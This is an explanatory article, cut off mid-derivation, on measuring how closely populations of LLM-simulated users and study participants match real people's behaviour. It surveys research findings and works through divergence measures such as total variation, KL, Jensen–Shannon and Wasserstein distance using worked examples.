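# Distributional fidelity metrics for judging whether LLM-simulated human partners behave like real people

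## What simulated partners are and what it means for them to match people

A simulated partner is a language model that plays a person in a conversation, game or experiment. The other participant may be an AI system, another simulated partner or a human. Researchers and companies use simulated partners because recruiting real people is slow and expensive. Distributional fidelity metrics measure how well a population of simulated people matches a real one. They compare the kinds of behaviour the simulated people produce, and how often each occurs, with records of what real people did.

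A user simulator is a simulated partner that plays the user of an AI assistant. For example, a shop may want to test an AI support agent before any customer uses it, so a developer instructs a second model to play a customer who wants a refund for a kettle that arrived broken. The model receives this goal, perhaps with a short profile of the customer, and writes an opening message. The support agent replies, and the customer model reads the whole conversation so far and writes the next message. The two alternate until the customer model signals that it has finished or the conversation reaches a set length. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each step as a draw from a probability distribution over possible messages, given the conversation so far and the profile. The same customer with the same goal may therefore answer differently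 on a second run.

### What they are for, and what a poor match costs

The shop can run thousands of refund conversations against a new version of its agent, count the failures and fix them before release. The count applies to real customers only to the extent that the simulated ones behave like them. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) explain that a simulator can go wrong by leaving out behaviour that real users show or by producing behaviour that they rarely show. If simulated customers never lose patience, the shop will miss every fault that only impatient customers trigger. Developers will also work on a problem that hardly any real customer would cause if a simulated customer sends a numbered list of requirements.

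The damage goes further in training, because the support agent adapts to the partner it practises with. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes flight-booking systems that learned by trial and error against simulated callers. Those callers would answer any number of questions at once, so the systems learned to ask for departure city, destination, date, time, airline, and window or aisle seat in a single turn. The learned strategies beat hand-written ones in simulation, but Schatzmann and colleagues expected them to do much worse with human callers, who are less likely to answer six questions at once.

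Simulated partners also stand in for participants in surveys and experiments, where their errors carry over into claims about people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Cui and colleagues, who reran 156 published experiments with language models as the participants. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in the human data. A researcher with only the simulated answers could not have told which effects were real.

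### Behaviour as a distribution

A distribution lists the possible outcomes and how often each one happens. Suppose the shop looks at 100 real customers and 100 simulated ones at the moment the support agent asks for an order number (these figures are invented).

| Reaction to the request | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the number at once | 55 | 92 |
| Cannot find the number | 25 | 8 |
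| Ignores the request and repeats the complaint | 12 | 0 |
| Leaves the conversation | 8 | 0 |

Each simulated conversation behind the right-hand column would look ordinary on its own, since plenty of real customers also hand over the number at once. But the proportions are wrong, which is a serious problem for the shop because a fifth of its real customers do something that its test never included.

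A behavioural feature is anything measurable in an interaction, such as the reaction to a request, the length of a message, or the sum a player offers in a bargaining game. The real column is the reference data, which is the recorded human behaviour used to judge the simulation. Distributional fidelity is how closely the simulated column matches the real one.

For numeric features, the comparison has to cover the spread and shape of the distribution as well as the average. If half of the real customers write 5 words and the other half write 45, a simulator that always writes 25 has the right average but writes messages unlike any real customer's in length. A match also holds only for the features measured and the people in the reference data. A simulator that matches kettle buyers on message length may be far off on politeness, or on message length among insurance buyers.

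### Three questions about realism

Calling a simulated partner "realistic" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for the others.

In a believability test, a judge, human or model, reads a transcript and decides whether a person could have written it. This measures surface plausibility. Hullman and colleagues found several versions of the test in research on simulated participants. Some researchers ask raters to pick out the human text, and others ask them to rank texts by believability. If raters cannot tell the difference, the researchers count that in the simulation's favour. But a rater who reads one transcript cannot tell how often that kind of customer appears.

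Distributional metrics measure whether simulated partners, as a population, match real people. This requires many simulated conversations and many real ones.

Some researchers test whether a simulated person matches a particular real one. They build a "digital twin" from someone's interviews or earlier survey answers and check its predictions against what that person says. In a 2024 study described by Hullman and colleagues, Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 people. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the twins reproduced people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. People don't always give the same answers twice, so their own consistency is a sensible ceiling for a twin's accuracy.

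A simulator can match a population while getting individuals wrong. If two customers' simulated twins were swapped, so that each behaved like the other customer, every total would stay the same but both twins would be wrong. A simulator can also predict most individuals correctly and still misrepresent the population. If each customer has a one-in-ten chance of walking away, the best single guess about any of them is that they will stay. A simulator that always makes this guess is right for about nine customers in ten, but it produces a population in which nobody ever leaves.

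Matching aggregate statistics does not guarantee believable conversations either. The simulators in the 2006 survey by Schatzmann and colleagues reproduced much of the variety in their training data, but they did not account for some traits that stay fixed during a call, such as the caller's expertise, cooperativeness and patience. If a simulator draws each reply independently from the frequencies of the whole population, the same customer can sound like an expert in one message and a beginner in the next.

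Whether simulated partners need to match a population or specific individuals depends on their use. The shop needs the right mix of customers, even if no simulated customer corresponds to a particular real one. A company that wants to predict how one named client will respond needs an individual match. Ni and colleagues arrange simulators along a similar scale, from an average user, through a persona such as "a 20-year-old programmer" and the role-play of a known figure, to an individual with a recorded history. For a persona, the population question applies within the group, so the test is whether simulated programmers of that age vary as real ones do. This kind of agreement, within a given group or situation, is conditional fidelity.

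### From telephone systems to survey samples

The population question is older than language models. In the early 2000s, researchers who built telephone systems for travel booking wanted the systems to learn by trial and error, but had too few recorded calls for this. They built statistical callers instead, by counting how often people responded to a given prompt in a given way and then drawing responses with those probabilities. In 2005, Schatzmann, Georgila and Young wrote in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that such a caller should both give responses that a real user might have given in the same context and reproduce the variety of the whole population, "not just an average user".

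Schatzmann and colleagues tested three simulators on a collection of 697 calls to four booking systems. For the first requirement, they replayed calls that they had kept out of training and compared each simulated response with the real one. About 40 per cent of the best simulator's predicted actions were correct, and it predicted about 33 per cent of the actions that callers took. They did not think this test was sufficient, because a booking system has to cope with every kind of response, not only the most likely ones. So they generated 150 conversations with each simulator and compared them with the real calls. The best simulator's average conversation length was within two turns of the real average, but lengths varied too little in all three. Misunderstandings were too rare. In the two better simulators, callers reached their goals more often than real callers did but took longer, perhaps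 because real callers hang up when a call drags on.

Some of these differences may have arisen because the simulated callers talked to a newly built booking system, as the four original ones were not available. To allow for this, the researchers used the range across the four original systems as their target, which showed roughly how much real behaviour varies with the system. They also pointed out that a simulator can easily do well on a single measure without being realistic. For example, one that hangs up after exactly the average number of turns gets a perfect score for average length. They therefore recommended a broad set of measures, and warned that even a match on all of them would not guarantee a realistic conversation.

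Williams (2007), in *A Method for Evaluating and Comparing User Simulations*, asked whether a simulation predicts how a system will perform with its real users, rather than whether it is realistic, which Williams considered too vague to measure. The system's designer first writes a rule for scoring each call. For a voice dialler at AT&T's research laboratory, which connected callers to colleagues by name, a correct transfer added 20 points, a wrong one subtracted 20, and each turn by the system subtracted 1. The Cramér–von Mises divergence then measures the difference between the score distributions of real and simulated calls on a scale from 0 to 1.

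Williams tried the measure on two simulated callers. One, written by hand, always answered as requested and never hung up. The other followed frequencies counted in 320 recorded calls, so it hung up about 9 per cent of the time when the system asked for a name. Both were tested with the same simulated speech recognition errors. Compared with 148 further real calls, the hand-written caller scored 0.20 and the statistical caller 0.067. The 320 recorded calls scored 0.098 against the same 148, which gives an early human–human baseline, the distance between two samples of real people. The statistical caller was therefore as close to real callers as the data could show. Williams also calculated that, because of sampling error, two simulators tested against 100 real calls must differ by 0.09 before they can be ranked with 95 per cent confidence. The two callers differ by about 0.13.

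With a single score, quite different calls can earn the same number of points, so the scores may match even when the lengths or success rates do not. Williams accepted this drawback, arguing that the designer's rule already expresses which differences matter. A longer journal article, *Evaluating user simulations with the Cramér–von Mises divergence* (2008), made the same argument and noted that researchers often judged new dialogue techniques only on simulated users.

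No measure became standard. *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations* (Pietquin and Hastie, 2012) lists eight properties that a good metric should have. For example, it should predict performance with real users, check whether whole sequences of actions make sense, and not penalize a simulator for plausible behaviour that is missing from the recordings. None of the thirteen metrics or families of metrics compared in the survey had all eight properties. The Cramér–von Mises divergence had most of them, but it ignores the order of events in a conversation, so a simulator can score well with dialogues that make little sense.

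Language models then changed how people build simulators. Ni and colleagues note that earlier simulators for recommender systems needed large amounts of user data and suited one form of recommendation, whereas a language model needs little more than a prompt. Williams's statistical caller hung up at a realistic rate because its builder had counted how often real callers did. A prompt about a broken kettle doesn't set such a rate, so how often the simulated customer walks away depends on what the model learned in training and is unknown until someone counts.

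Political scientists came to the problem separately, through survey research. They gave GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, the age, race, income, party and other details of real respondents to American surveys, and compared the model's answers with the human ones. In 2023 they proposed the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output match those in human groups. A model can write text that passes as human and still lack algorithmic fidelity. It can also get national totals right without it, for example by making Democrats too hostile to a policy and Republicans too friendly to it. The concept doesn't cover interaction, because survey respondents answer fixed questions. The customer with the kettle reacts to what the support agent has just said, so a small difference early on can lead to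 a different conversation.

By 2026, researchers were validating simulated participants by testing believability, comparing distributions and checking individual accuracy, often using several of these methods in the same study. Hullman and colleagues found little consensus on what it takes to show that a simulation is valid. Mehri and colleagues still called it an open question whether user simulators capture the range of real behaviour. They tested 24 simulators, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on coding and writing conversations. Every simulator was many times further from real users than two samples of real users were from each other.

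## Why believable conversations can add up to an unrealistic population

A simulator can misrepresent the people it simulates even if every one of its conversations passes a believability test, because judges see only one transcript at a time. Averaging their ratings over many transcripts does not solve the problem.

### What an average rating rewards

Developers often average judges' ratings into a single score. This score is the sum of *q* × *r* over all behaviours, where *q* is the share of the simulator's conversations that show a behaviour and *r* is the average rating judges give those conversations. The sum doesn't include how often real people show each behaviour, so the simulator scores highest by always producing the behaviour judges rate best.

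The figures below are invented and use the earlier example of the shop with the broken kettles. They give the mix of 100 real customers and the ratings that judges would give their conversations.

| Kind of customer | Real customers | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Polite and patient | 60 | 4.6 |
| Curt | 25 | 4.2 |
| Angry, repeats the complaint | 10 | 3.8 |
| Leaves without replying | 5 | 3.4 |

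A simulator that copied these proportions exactly would score 4.36, while one that produced 100 polite and patient customers would score 4.6. If the developer chose the one with the higher score, the shop would not test its support agent on the 40 per cent of customers who are curt, angry or quick to leave.

A better judge of individual conversations would not help. All four kinds of customer exist, so a judge who always recognised realistic customers would give every conversation full marks, and the two simulators would tie. Even a judge who used the true frequencies as ratings (0.60 for a polite customer, 0.25 for a curt one and so on) would rate the all-polite population above the realistic mix, by 0.60 to about 0.44. The missing variety is visible only across many conversations. If 60 per cent of real customers are polite, ten customers chosen at random would all be polite only about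 six times in a thousand.

Researchers still validate simulators by rating single conversations. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) describes a simulator of complaining customers. Annotators with at least two years in the service industry rated 200 of its dialogues for realism. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, and 85.6 per cent of the ratings were 4 or 5. The annotators also rated whether the customer kept to the assigned persona, responded to what the agent had said and ended the conversation appropriately. Those ratings were high too, but none of the four ratings measures whether simulated customers accept an offer, argue or give up as often as real customers do.

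Alan Turing introduced the test of asking a judge to tell a machine from a human in his 1950 imitation game. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) object that the yes-or-no verdict depends on how fluent the judge expects a human to be and doesn't show which human traits are missing. Every new simulator also needs new judges. The researchers argue that as models improve, passing becomes a matter of imitating style.

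Their alternative is to rerun 12 published experiments with simulated participants and check whether the original effects reappear. They tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 6,588 simulated participants for each way of setting up a model. The best set-up scored 0.589 out of 1 for agreement on whether an effect exists and in which direction. No set-up scored above 0.292 for the size of the effects. This test is more informative than a judge's verdict, but an effect is a difference between group averages, so a simulation could reproduce it with far too little variety within each group.

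Few researchers check whether simulated responses are distributed like those of real people. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for research participants. Of the 52 that applied the models' predictions empirically, 35 tested only averages, 11 tested distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers. The review didn't specifically cover developers of user simulators, whose practices may differ.

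All six papers on individual answers used average accuracy, which has the same weakness as an average rating. Ahn and colleagues showed this by predicting that everybody would give the same answer, the average of the other participants' answers. On four datasets, this prediction was more accurate than the language models' predictions by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100, although it contains no variety.

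### What people write back to a chatbot

*Real or Robotic?* by Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) is the largest direct comparison of simulated and real chatbot users. It draws on WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and a chatbot, usually GPT-3.5. Given a person's opening message and the chatbot's answer, a model had to write the person's next message or indicate that the person would stop there. The researchers first ran nine models, mostly open-weight models from 2024, with 46 prompts on 2,000 conversations. They then ran three of them, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large and Mixtral 8x7B, on 100,000 conversations.

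The clearest mismatch was in how often conversations continued after the chatbot's first answer. Of the 2,000 people in the smaller sample, 761 (38 per cent) wrote again, while the simulated users did so in 87.1 to 98.6 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A judge would have no reason to object to any one of those extra messages, since many real people also wrote again.

When both the person and the model continued, the researchers compared the two messages on 21 measures, such as length, politeness, punctuation and meaning. For each measure they calculated a correlation, which is high if the model writes longer or politer messages in the same conversations where people do. The averages were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. These correlations are low, but the next message is hard for anyone to guess. Twelve of the researchers tried the task themselves and did no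 better than the models, except on sentence structure. They were also better than the models at predicting when a conversation would end, but only a little better than chance.

Low correlations alone therefore don't show that the models cover a narrow range. Better evidence comes from the 100,000 conversations, where Ivey and colleagues looked for features that went with a closer match. The models did better when the person's opening message was long, polite and free of typing errors, which is how the models write, and worse when it was abusive. The researchers concluded that the models have their own style and match the people who share it. This evidence is indirect because the researchers scored pairs of messages and did not measure the distance between two distributions.

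GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than the older models, and letting simulators read up to ten earlier messages didn't help either. Results in Chinese and Russian were similar to those in English.

### Misunderstandings, interruptions and other friction

Real conversations contain a lot of friction, which a judge may well mark down. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, introduced a test called CoCoEval to count it. They took 300 excerpts from business, academic and government meetings and from debates. Given a summary of the discussion and the latest 30 turns, a model wrote the next 30 for all the speakers. A second model, o4-mini, checked each turn of the simulated and real continuations for ten kinds of behaviour. It also rated each continuation as a whole, from 1 to 10, for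 consistency and for collaborativeness.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.1 writing one turn at a time. The researchers only prompted one version to write like the people in the meeting, and first fine-tuned the other (trained it further) on human conversations. The figures for behaviours are average counts per 30 turns.

| | People | GPT-4.1, prompted | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
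| Consistency rating | 5.2 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Collaborativeness rating | 5.7 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Misunderstanding | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Interruption | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Evasive answer | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |

Earlier work often treated a higher rating for consistency or collaboration as a sign of a better simulation. By that standard, the prompted model scores higher than real people, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 score higher still, between 9.2 and 9.9. Aiming for the human rating instead of the maximum would avoid this mistake, but the fine-tuned model would still pass. Its ratings are almost identical to the human ones, even though it repeats itself five times as often as people do. Its excess repetition and its shortage of most other kinds of friction happen to cancel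 out in the overall rating.

Telling the models to include the ten behaviours as often as they had occurred in the meeting so far did not work either. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 produced so many that their ratings fell below 2. Kamoi and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play the user in 25 recorded chatbot conversations. Seven of the ten behaviours disappeared, and persistent disagreement fell from 0.92 to 0.20 per continuation.

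These counts depend on the accuracy of the labels. Five human annotators checked 1,080 turns. They agreed well about which conversations had more interruptions, and o4-mini's counts showed a similar pattern, although it found only 12 interruptions, compared with their average of 33. The annotators' counts of misunderstandings were almost unrelated to one another, so that row of the table is weak evidence, but the figures for repetition are more reliable.

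### Where the variety goes

One suspected cause is the training that turns a language model into an assistant. A base model has only learned to predict the next word in a large body of text, much of it written by ordinary people. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give correct, helpful answers, which ordinary people often don't do.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this on records of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants. They calculated the probability a model assigned to each response a participant gave. A model scores badly if it treats real but unusual responses as nearly impossible. Across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, base models almost always predicted people better than the assistants built from them.

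The differences were small on average, at 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations depending on the kind of training, but they have grown. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. Lost variety doesn't fully explain the gap. Binz and colleagues found that assistants' single best guess was right less often after training, which wouldn't happen if they had only become more certain of the same answers. Further training can also help. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses, predicted people better than its base model did, even on experiments not in its training data.

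Ivey and colleagues found less reason to blame assistant training. Their base models were somewhat better at ending conversations but no better at matching people's style, and often worse on other features of the text. The two results may be compatible. Binz and colleagues measured the probability of a response within a transcript, which suits a base model. Ivey and colleagues asked for a free-written message, using prompts they had chosen because they worked well with assistant models.

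Another explanation is that a model falls back on its default idea of what a typical person would do, whichever person it plays. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, built characters from 2,414 real respondents to a Turkish values survey. In each run, 40 characters separately chose one of several options in an everyday scenario. Özkan also asked the same model, from the Qwen family, to state how the whole population would divide. The most popular option averaged 36 per cent of the choices in the stated distribution, but 69 per cent when the characters chose. Their choices were most concentrated in scenarios where one option was plainly the sensible one.

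So the model could describe more variety than its characters showed. Both outputs came from the same model, so comparing them doesn't show which is closer to real Turkish choices. Özkan also raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. In the survey tests, the spread of answers was still only about half the human spread. A higher temperature makes each character's choices more random, but the missing variation was between characters.

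Describing each character in more detail, the obvious remedy, can make personas more alike. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of models as they answered the same questions in different personas. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between personas was 14.38 when they specified only age and gender, and 5.90 when they were most detailed. Because these distances don't measure behaviour, the researchers also tested predictions about marketing and user behaviour. Personas with only age and gender were right 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 51 to 53 per cent for detailed customer profiles.

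*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) likewise reports that personas that should act differently end up acting alike. Training models specifically to play personas narrowed the simulated population further. The paper calls assistant-style alignment training a plausible but unproven contributor.

### What a reader notices and a count misses

Rating single conversations catches incoherence that comparing overall frequencies can miss. Suppose someone randomly swapped customers' messages among the shop's 100 real transcripts, keeping each message in its original position in the conversation. The frequencies of every message length, tone and type of request would still match the reference data exactly. But a customer might now supply an order number and then complain of never having received one. A judge would quickly reject most of these conversations.

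Simulators do produce this kind of nonsense. In one WildChat conversation, a person asked for a probability calculation about blood pressure, and the chatbot explained the method. The simulated person replied, in part, "I feel a sense of wonder at the intricacies of the human experience." The length, spelling and politeness of that sentence are within the human range.

Reading transcripts also helps explain a suspicious count. CoCoEval found that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 repeated itself too often, and Kamoi and colleagues read the conversations to find out how. In one simulated meeting, a manager and two colleagues spent several turns just agreeing with one another. In a discussion written by GPT-5.1, a professor had to correct the same misunderstanding repeatedly.

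A developer can add such faults to the list of behavioural features, for example by counting the customers who contradict themselves. This works only for faults somebody has thought of, whereas a judge can object to a fault that isn't on the list. The two approaches sometimes agree. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant and colleagues, 2026) compared models playing technical-support customers, and human judges picked the same best and worst simulators as a classifier trained to separate real from simulated conversations.

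## Measuring the distance between two distributions

Researchers compare simulated and real people as populations by reducing two lists of frequencies, one for each population, to a single number. The number is 0 when the lists match and grows as they differ more. Several formulas can produce this number, but they are sensitive to different faults, so they can rank the same simulators differently.

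Suppose the shop's support agent answers a question, and the shop sorts each customer's reaction into one of four kinds. The shares below are invented. P is the people's distribution and Q is the simulator's. For a single reaction, *p* is its share in P and *q* is its share in Q.

| Reaction | People (*p*) | Simulated customers (*q*) | Difference (*q* − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
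| Clarification | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| No comment | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Praise | 0.05 | 0.40 | +0.35 |

### Total variation distance

The simplest formula adds up the differences, ignoring their signs, and halves the total:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the reactions". Here the differences add up to 0.70, and the total variation distance is half of that, 0.35. Halving corrects for double counting, because a customer who praises instead of complaining changes two rows of the table. A distance of 0.35 means that 35 of every 100 simulated customers would have to react differently for the two columns to match. The distance is 1 if the people and the simulator have no reactions in common.

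Total variation suits categories that have no natural order, such as these reactions, but it has the weakness of treating a gap of five percentage points the same wherever it occurs. A simulator that never praises and says nothing in 65 per cent of cases, but otherwise matches people, has a total variation distance of 0.05. So does one that asks for clarification in 20 per cent of cases and says nothing in 55 per cent, but otherwise matches. The distance is the same even though the first simulator has lost a whole kind of behaviour and the second has only got two proportions slightly wrong.

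### Kullback–Leibler divergence, recall and precision

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios instead of differences, and it comes in two directions:

Forward KL(P‖Q) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Backward KL(Q‖P) = Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Forward KL is the average extra surprise of an observer who has learned what to expect from the simulator and then watches real customers, compared with someone who knew the true shares. An event with probability *q* carries a surprise of −ln *q*, so rare events are more surprising. For backward KL, the observer has learned from real customers and watches the simulator.

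The next table shows what each reaction contributes, rounded to three decimals.

| Reaction | Term in forward KL | Term in backward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 0.461 | −0.046 |
| Clarification | 0.094 | −0.050 |
| No comment | 0.109 | −0.091 |
| Praise | −0.104 | 0.832 |
| Total | 0.560 | 0.644 |

Individual terms in a KL divergence can be negative, but their sum never is. Complaints account for most of forward KL because people complain ten times as often as the simulator does, while praise accounts for most of backward KL because the simulator praises eight times as often as people do.

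Mehri and colleagues relate the two directions to recall and precision, terms that researchers also use for image generators. A simulator that misses human behaviour has low recall, which raises forward KL, while one that adds behaviour people rarely show has low precision, which raises backward KL. In the example, the missing complaints are a recall problem and the invented praise is a precision problem.

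A developer who looks at only one direction of KL can choose the wrong simulator. A simulator that never commented would have a backward KL of ln(1/0.60), or 0.511, which is better than the 0.644 in the example because people often say nothing. Its forward KL would be infinite, because people sometimes complain, ask for clarification or give praise, and the simulator never does.

The two directions don't separate the two faults completely, because shares have to add up to 1, so a simulator that praises too much must do something else too little. The terms for individual behaviours are often more useful to a developer than the totals, because the developer can see from them which behaviours to fix.

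### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

In the example, the average distribution M has shares of 0.11, 0.115, 0.55 and 0.225. The KL divergence from M is 0.136 for people and 0.119 for the simulator, so JS, the mean of the two, is 0.128. Swapping people and the simulator gives the same JS. Any behaviour that either population shows has a nonzero share in M, so JS is always finite.

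*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains JS with a guessing problem. An observer sees a single draw from one of two distributions and doesn't know which. JS is the average amount by which that draw reduces the observer's uncertainty about its source. For the shop, it is how much one reaction reveals, on average, about whether the customer is real. The number of reactions an observer needs to tell whether the customer is real is roughly proportional to 1/JS.

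Readers need to check which version a paper reports. With natural logarithms, JS has a maximum of ln 2 (about 0.693). With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 1, and the example's 0.128 becomes 0.185. Some researchers take the square root and call it the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.358 here with natural logarithms. Its advantage is that, as with distances on a map, going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

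JS distinguishes the two simulators that total variation could not, at about 0.018 for the one that never praises and 0.002 for the one with slightly wrong proportions. The two measures are still related. *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions* (Corander, Remes and Koski, 2021) derives limits on JS from the square of the total variation distance. The derivation starts from Pinsker's inequality, by which KL is at least twice that square. M lies halfway between P and Q, so its total variation distance from each is half of TV(P, Q), and JS is at least ½ TV². A JS of 0.128 therefore rules out a total variation distance above 0.51.

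JS is symmetric, so it doesn't show whether a simulator leaves out behaviour found in real people or adds behaviour that isn't. Mehri and colleagues therefore report it alongside both KL divergences.

### Wasserstein distance for ordered values

None of these formulas accounts for how far apart two values are. This doesn't matter for categories such as complaints and praise, but it does for numbers. Suppose four people send 2, 4, 6 and 12 messages, and simulated users always send 6. Both averages are 6, and the total variation distance is 0.75. It would be 1 whether the simulated users always sent 7 messages or always sent 60.

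The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one distribution have to move, on average, to match the other. For two lists of the same length, it is the average gap after sorting both and pairing the values in order. The gaps here are 4, 2, 0 and 6, so the distance is 3 messages. The distance would be 3.5 for a simulator that always sent 7 messages and 54 for one that always sent 60.

The general formula for a single numeric feature is:

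W(P, Q) = ∫ |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)| dt

F(t) is the share of values no greater than t. The integral is the area between the two curves. The table below shows how to calculate it for the same example.

| Range of t | People's F | Simulator's F | Gap | Width | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 6 to 12 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 6 | 1.5 |

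The areas again add up to 3. No simulator that always gives one number can do better, because the people differ from one another.

The distance suits counts, prices, test scores and ratings. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) applied it to nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order, and tested models including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The models often reproduced the effects found in people, but the spread of their decisions differed from that of people's decisions, which contributed much of the distance.

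A Wasserstein distance has the units of the feature, so a distance of 3 messages can't be compared with a distance of 3 dollars. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on ten memory tasks. To put the tasks on a common scale, it divides each score by the range of possible scores, calculates the distance and subtracts it from 1 to measure similarity. This works well for a test with a fixed maximum score but is less suitable for a feature without a natural limit, such as the number of messages in a conversation. A distance of 3 messages is 0.15 of the range if conversations may run to 20 messages, but raising the limit to 100 would cut it to 0.03 without any change in behaviour.

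Extreme values also strongly affect the distance. If the fourth person had sent 112 messages instead of 12, the distance would rise from 3 to 28. But a rare, important behaviour may hardly affect the distance if its value is close to common ones. A developer interested in customers who leave after one message should also count them as a separate category.

KL and JS can also compare numerical data, but this requires sorting the values into bins first, such as 1–5 and 6–10 messages. The choice of bins affects the result. If the bins are very narrow, two samples may hardly overlap even when their values are close.

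### Empty categories and smoothing

In the earlier order-number example, some real customers ignored the shop's request or left the conversation, but no simulated customer did either. Forward KL is infinite here because *q* is zero where *p* is not. JS is 0.116 and total variation is 0.37.

Infinity is an overreaction to a count of zero. A simulator that makes customers leave 3 per cent of the time would still produce no such customer in about one batch of 100 in twenty. The usual remedy is smoothing, in which researchers add a small constant α to every count:

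*q* = (count + α) / (*n* + *k*α)

Here *n* is the number of simulated customers and *k* is the number of categories. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) analyses an estimator of this kind, which adds the constant only to the counts in the second distribution, where a zero causes the problem. In the shop's order-number example, this estimator gives very different results for different constants.

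| Constant added to each count | Forward KL |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 1.39 |
| 0 | Infinite |

Every row uses the same data. When a simulator misses whole behaviours, forward KL depends largely on how rare we assume those behaviours are in the simulator. Forward KL values are therefore comparable only if researchers used the same smoothing constant and categories, and similar sample sizes. JS needs no smoothing, which is a good reason to report it as well.

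### Why JS cannot exceed a quarter of the two KL divergences

JS and KL are linked by an inequality that makes a useful check on published figures:

JS(P, Q) ≤ ¼ [KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)]

Furuichi and Mitroi (2011), in *Mathematical inequalities for some divergences*, prove it from the fact that the ordinary average of two numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For each behaviour, this means that *m* = ½(*p* + *q*) is at least √(*pq*). Dividing *p* by the larger number gives the smaller result, so:

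ln(*p*/*m*) ≤ ln(*p*/√(*pq*)) = ½ ln(*p*/*q*)

Multiplying by *p* and summing over all behaviours shows that KL(P‖M) is at most half of KL(P‖Q). By the same argument, KL(Q‖M) is at most half of KL(Q‖P). JS is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), so it is at most a quarter of KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P).

In the example with complaints and praise, JS is 0.128, well below the limit of 0.301. *Bounds on Non-Symmetric Divergence Measures in Terms of Symmetric Divergence Measures* proves that KL(P‖M) is at most 4/27 of the sum. The same is true with P and Q exchanged, so JS is also at most 4/27 of the sum, which lowers the limit to 0.178.

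JS should be no more than a quarter of the sum of forward and backward KL, but the main results of Mehri and colleagues exceed this limit. For GPT-5.4 on coding conversations, they report a forward KL of 0.261, a backward KL of 0.265 and a JS of 0.248, when the limit is 0.132. Different logarithms cannot explain this, since the limit would be only 0.19 even if JS were in base 2. The most likely explanation is that the researchers smoothed the distributions more heavily for KL than for JS. They used a constant of 1/*k*, with *k* = 500 categories. If they added it to each share rather than each count, the additions would sum to 1, and half of every smoothed distribution would be uniform. This would shrink the KL values considerably. Readers can still compare simulators within each measure, but should not compare the size of KL values with that of JS values.

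### How far apart two samples of the same people are

Even a perfect simulator would not score 0, because two finite samples from one population differ by chance. For JS, the expected size of this difference is roughly:

(*k* − 1) / (4*n*)

where *k* is the number of categories and *n* the number of people in each sample. The derivation uses entropy, H(P) = −Σ *p* ln *p*, which measures how varied a distribution is. JS is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the two entropies:

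JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

A sample tends to look less varied than the population it came from, partly because it may miss rare behaviours. To find out by how much, let *s* be the observed share of a behaviour whose true share is *p*. If the errors are small, the sample's entropy is approximately:

H(P) + (terms that average to zero) − ½ Σ (*s* − *p*)² / *p*

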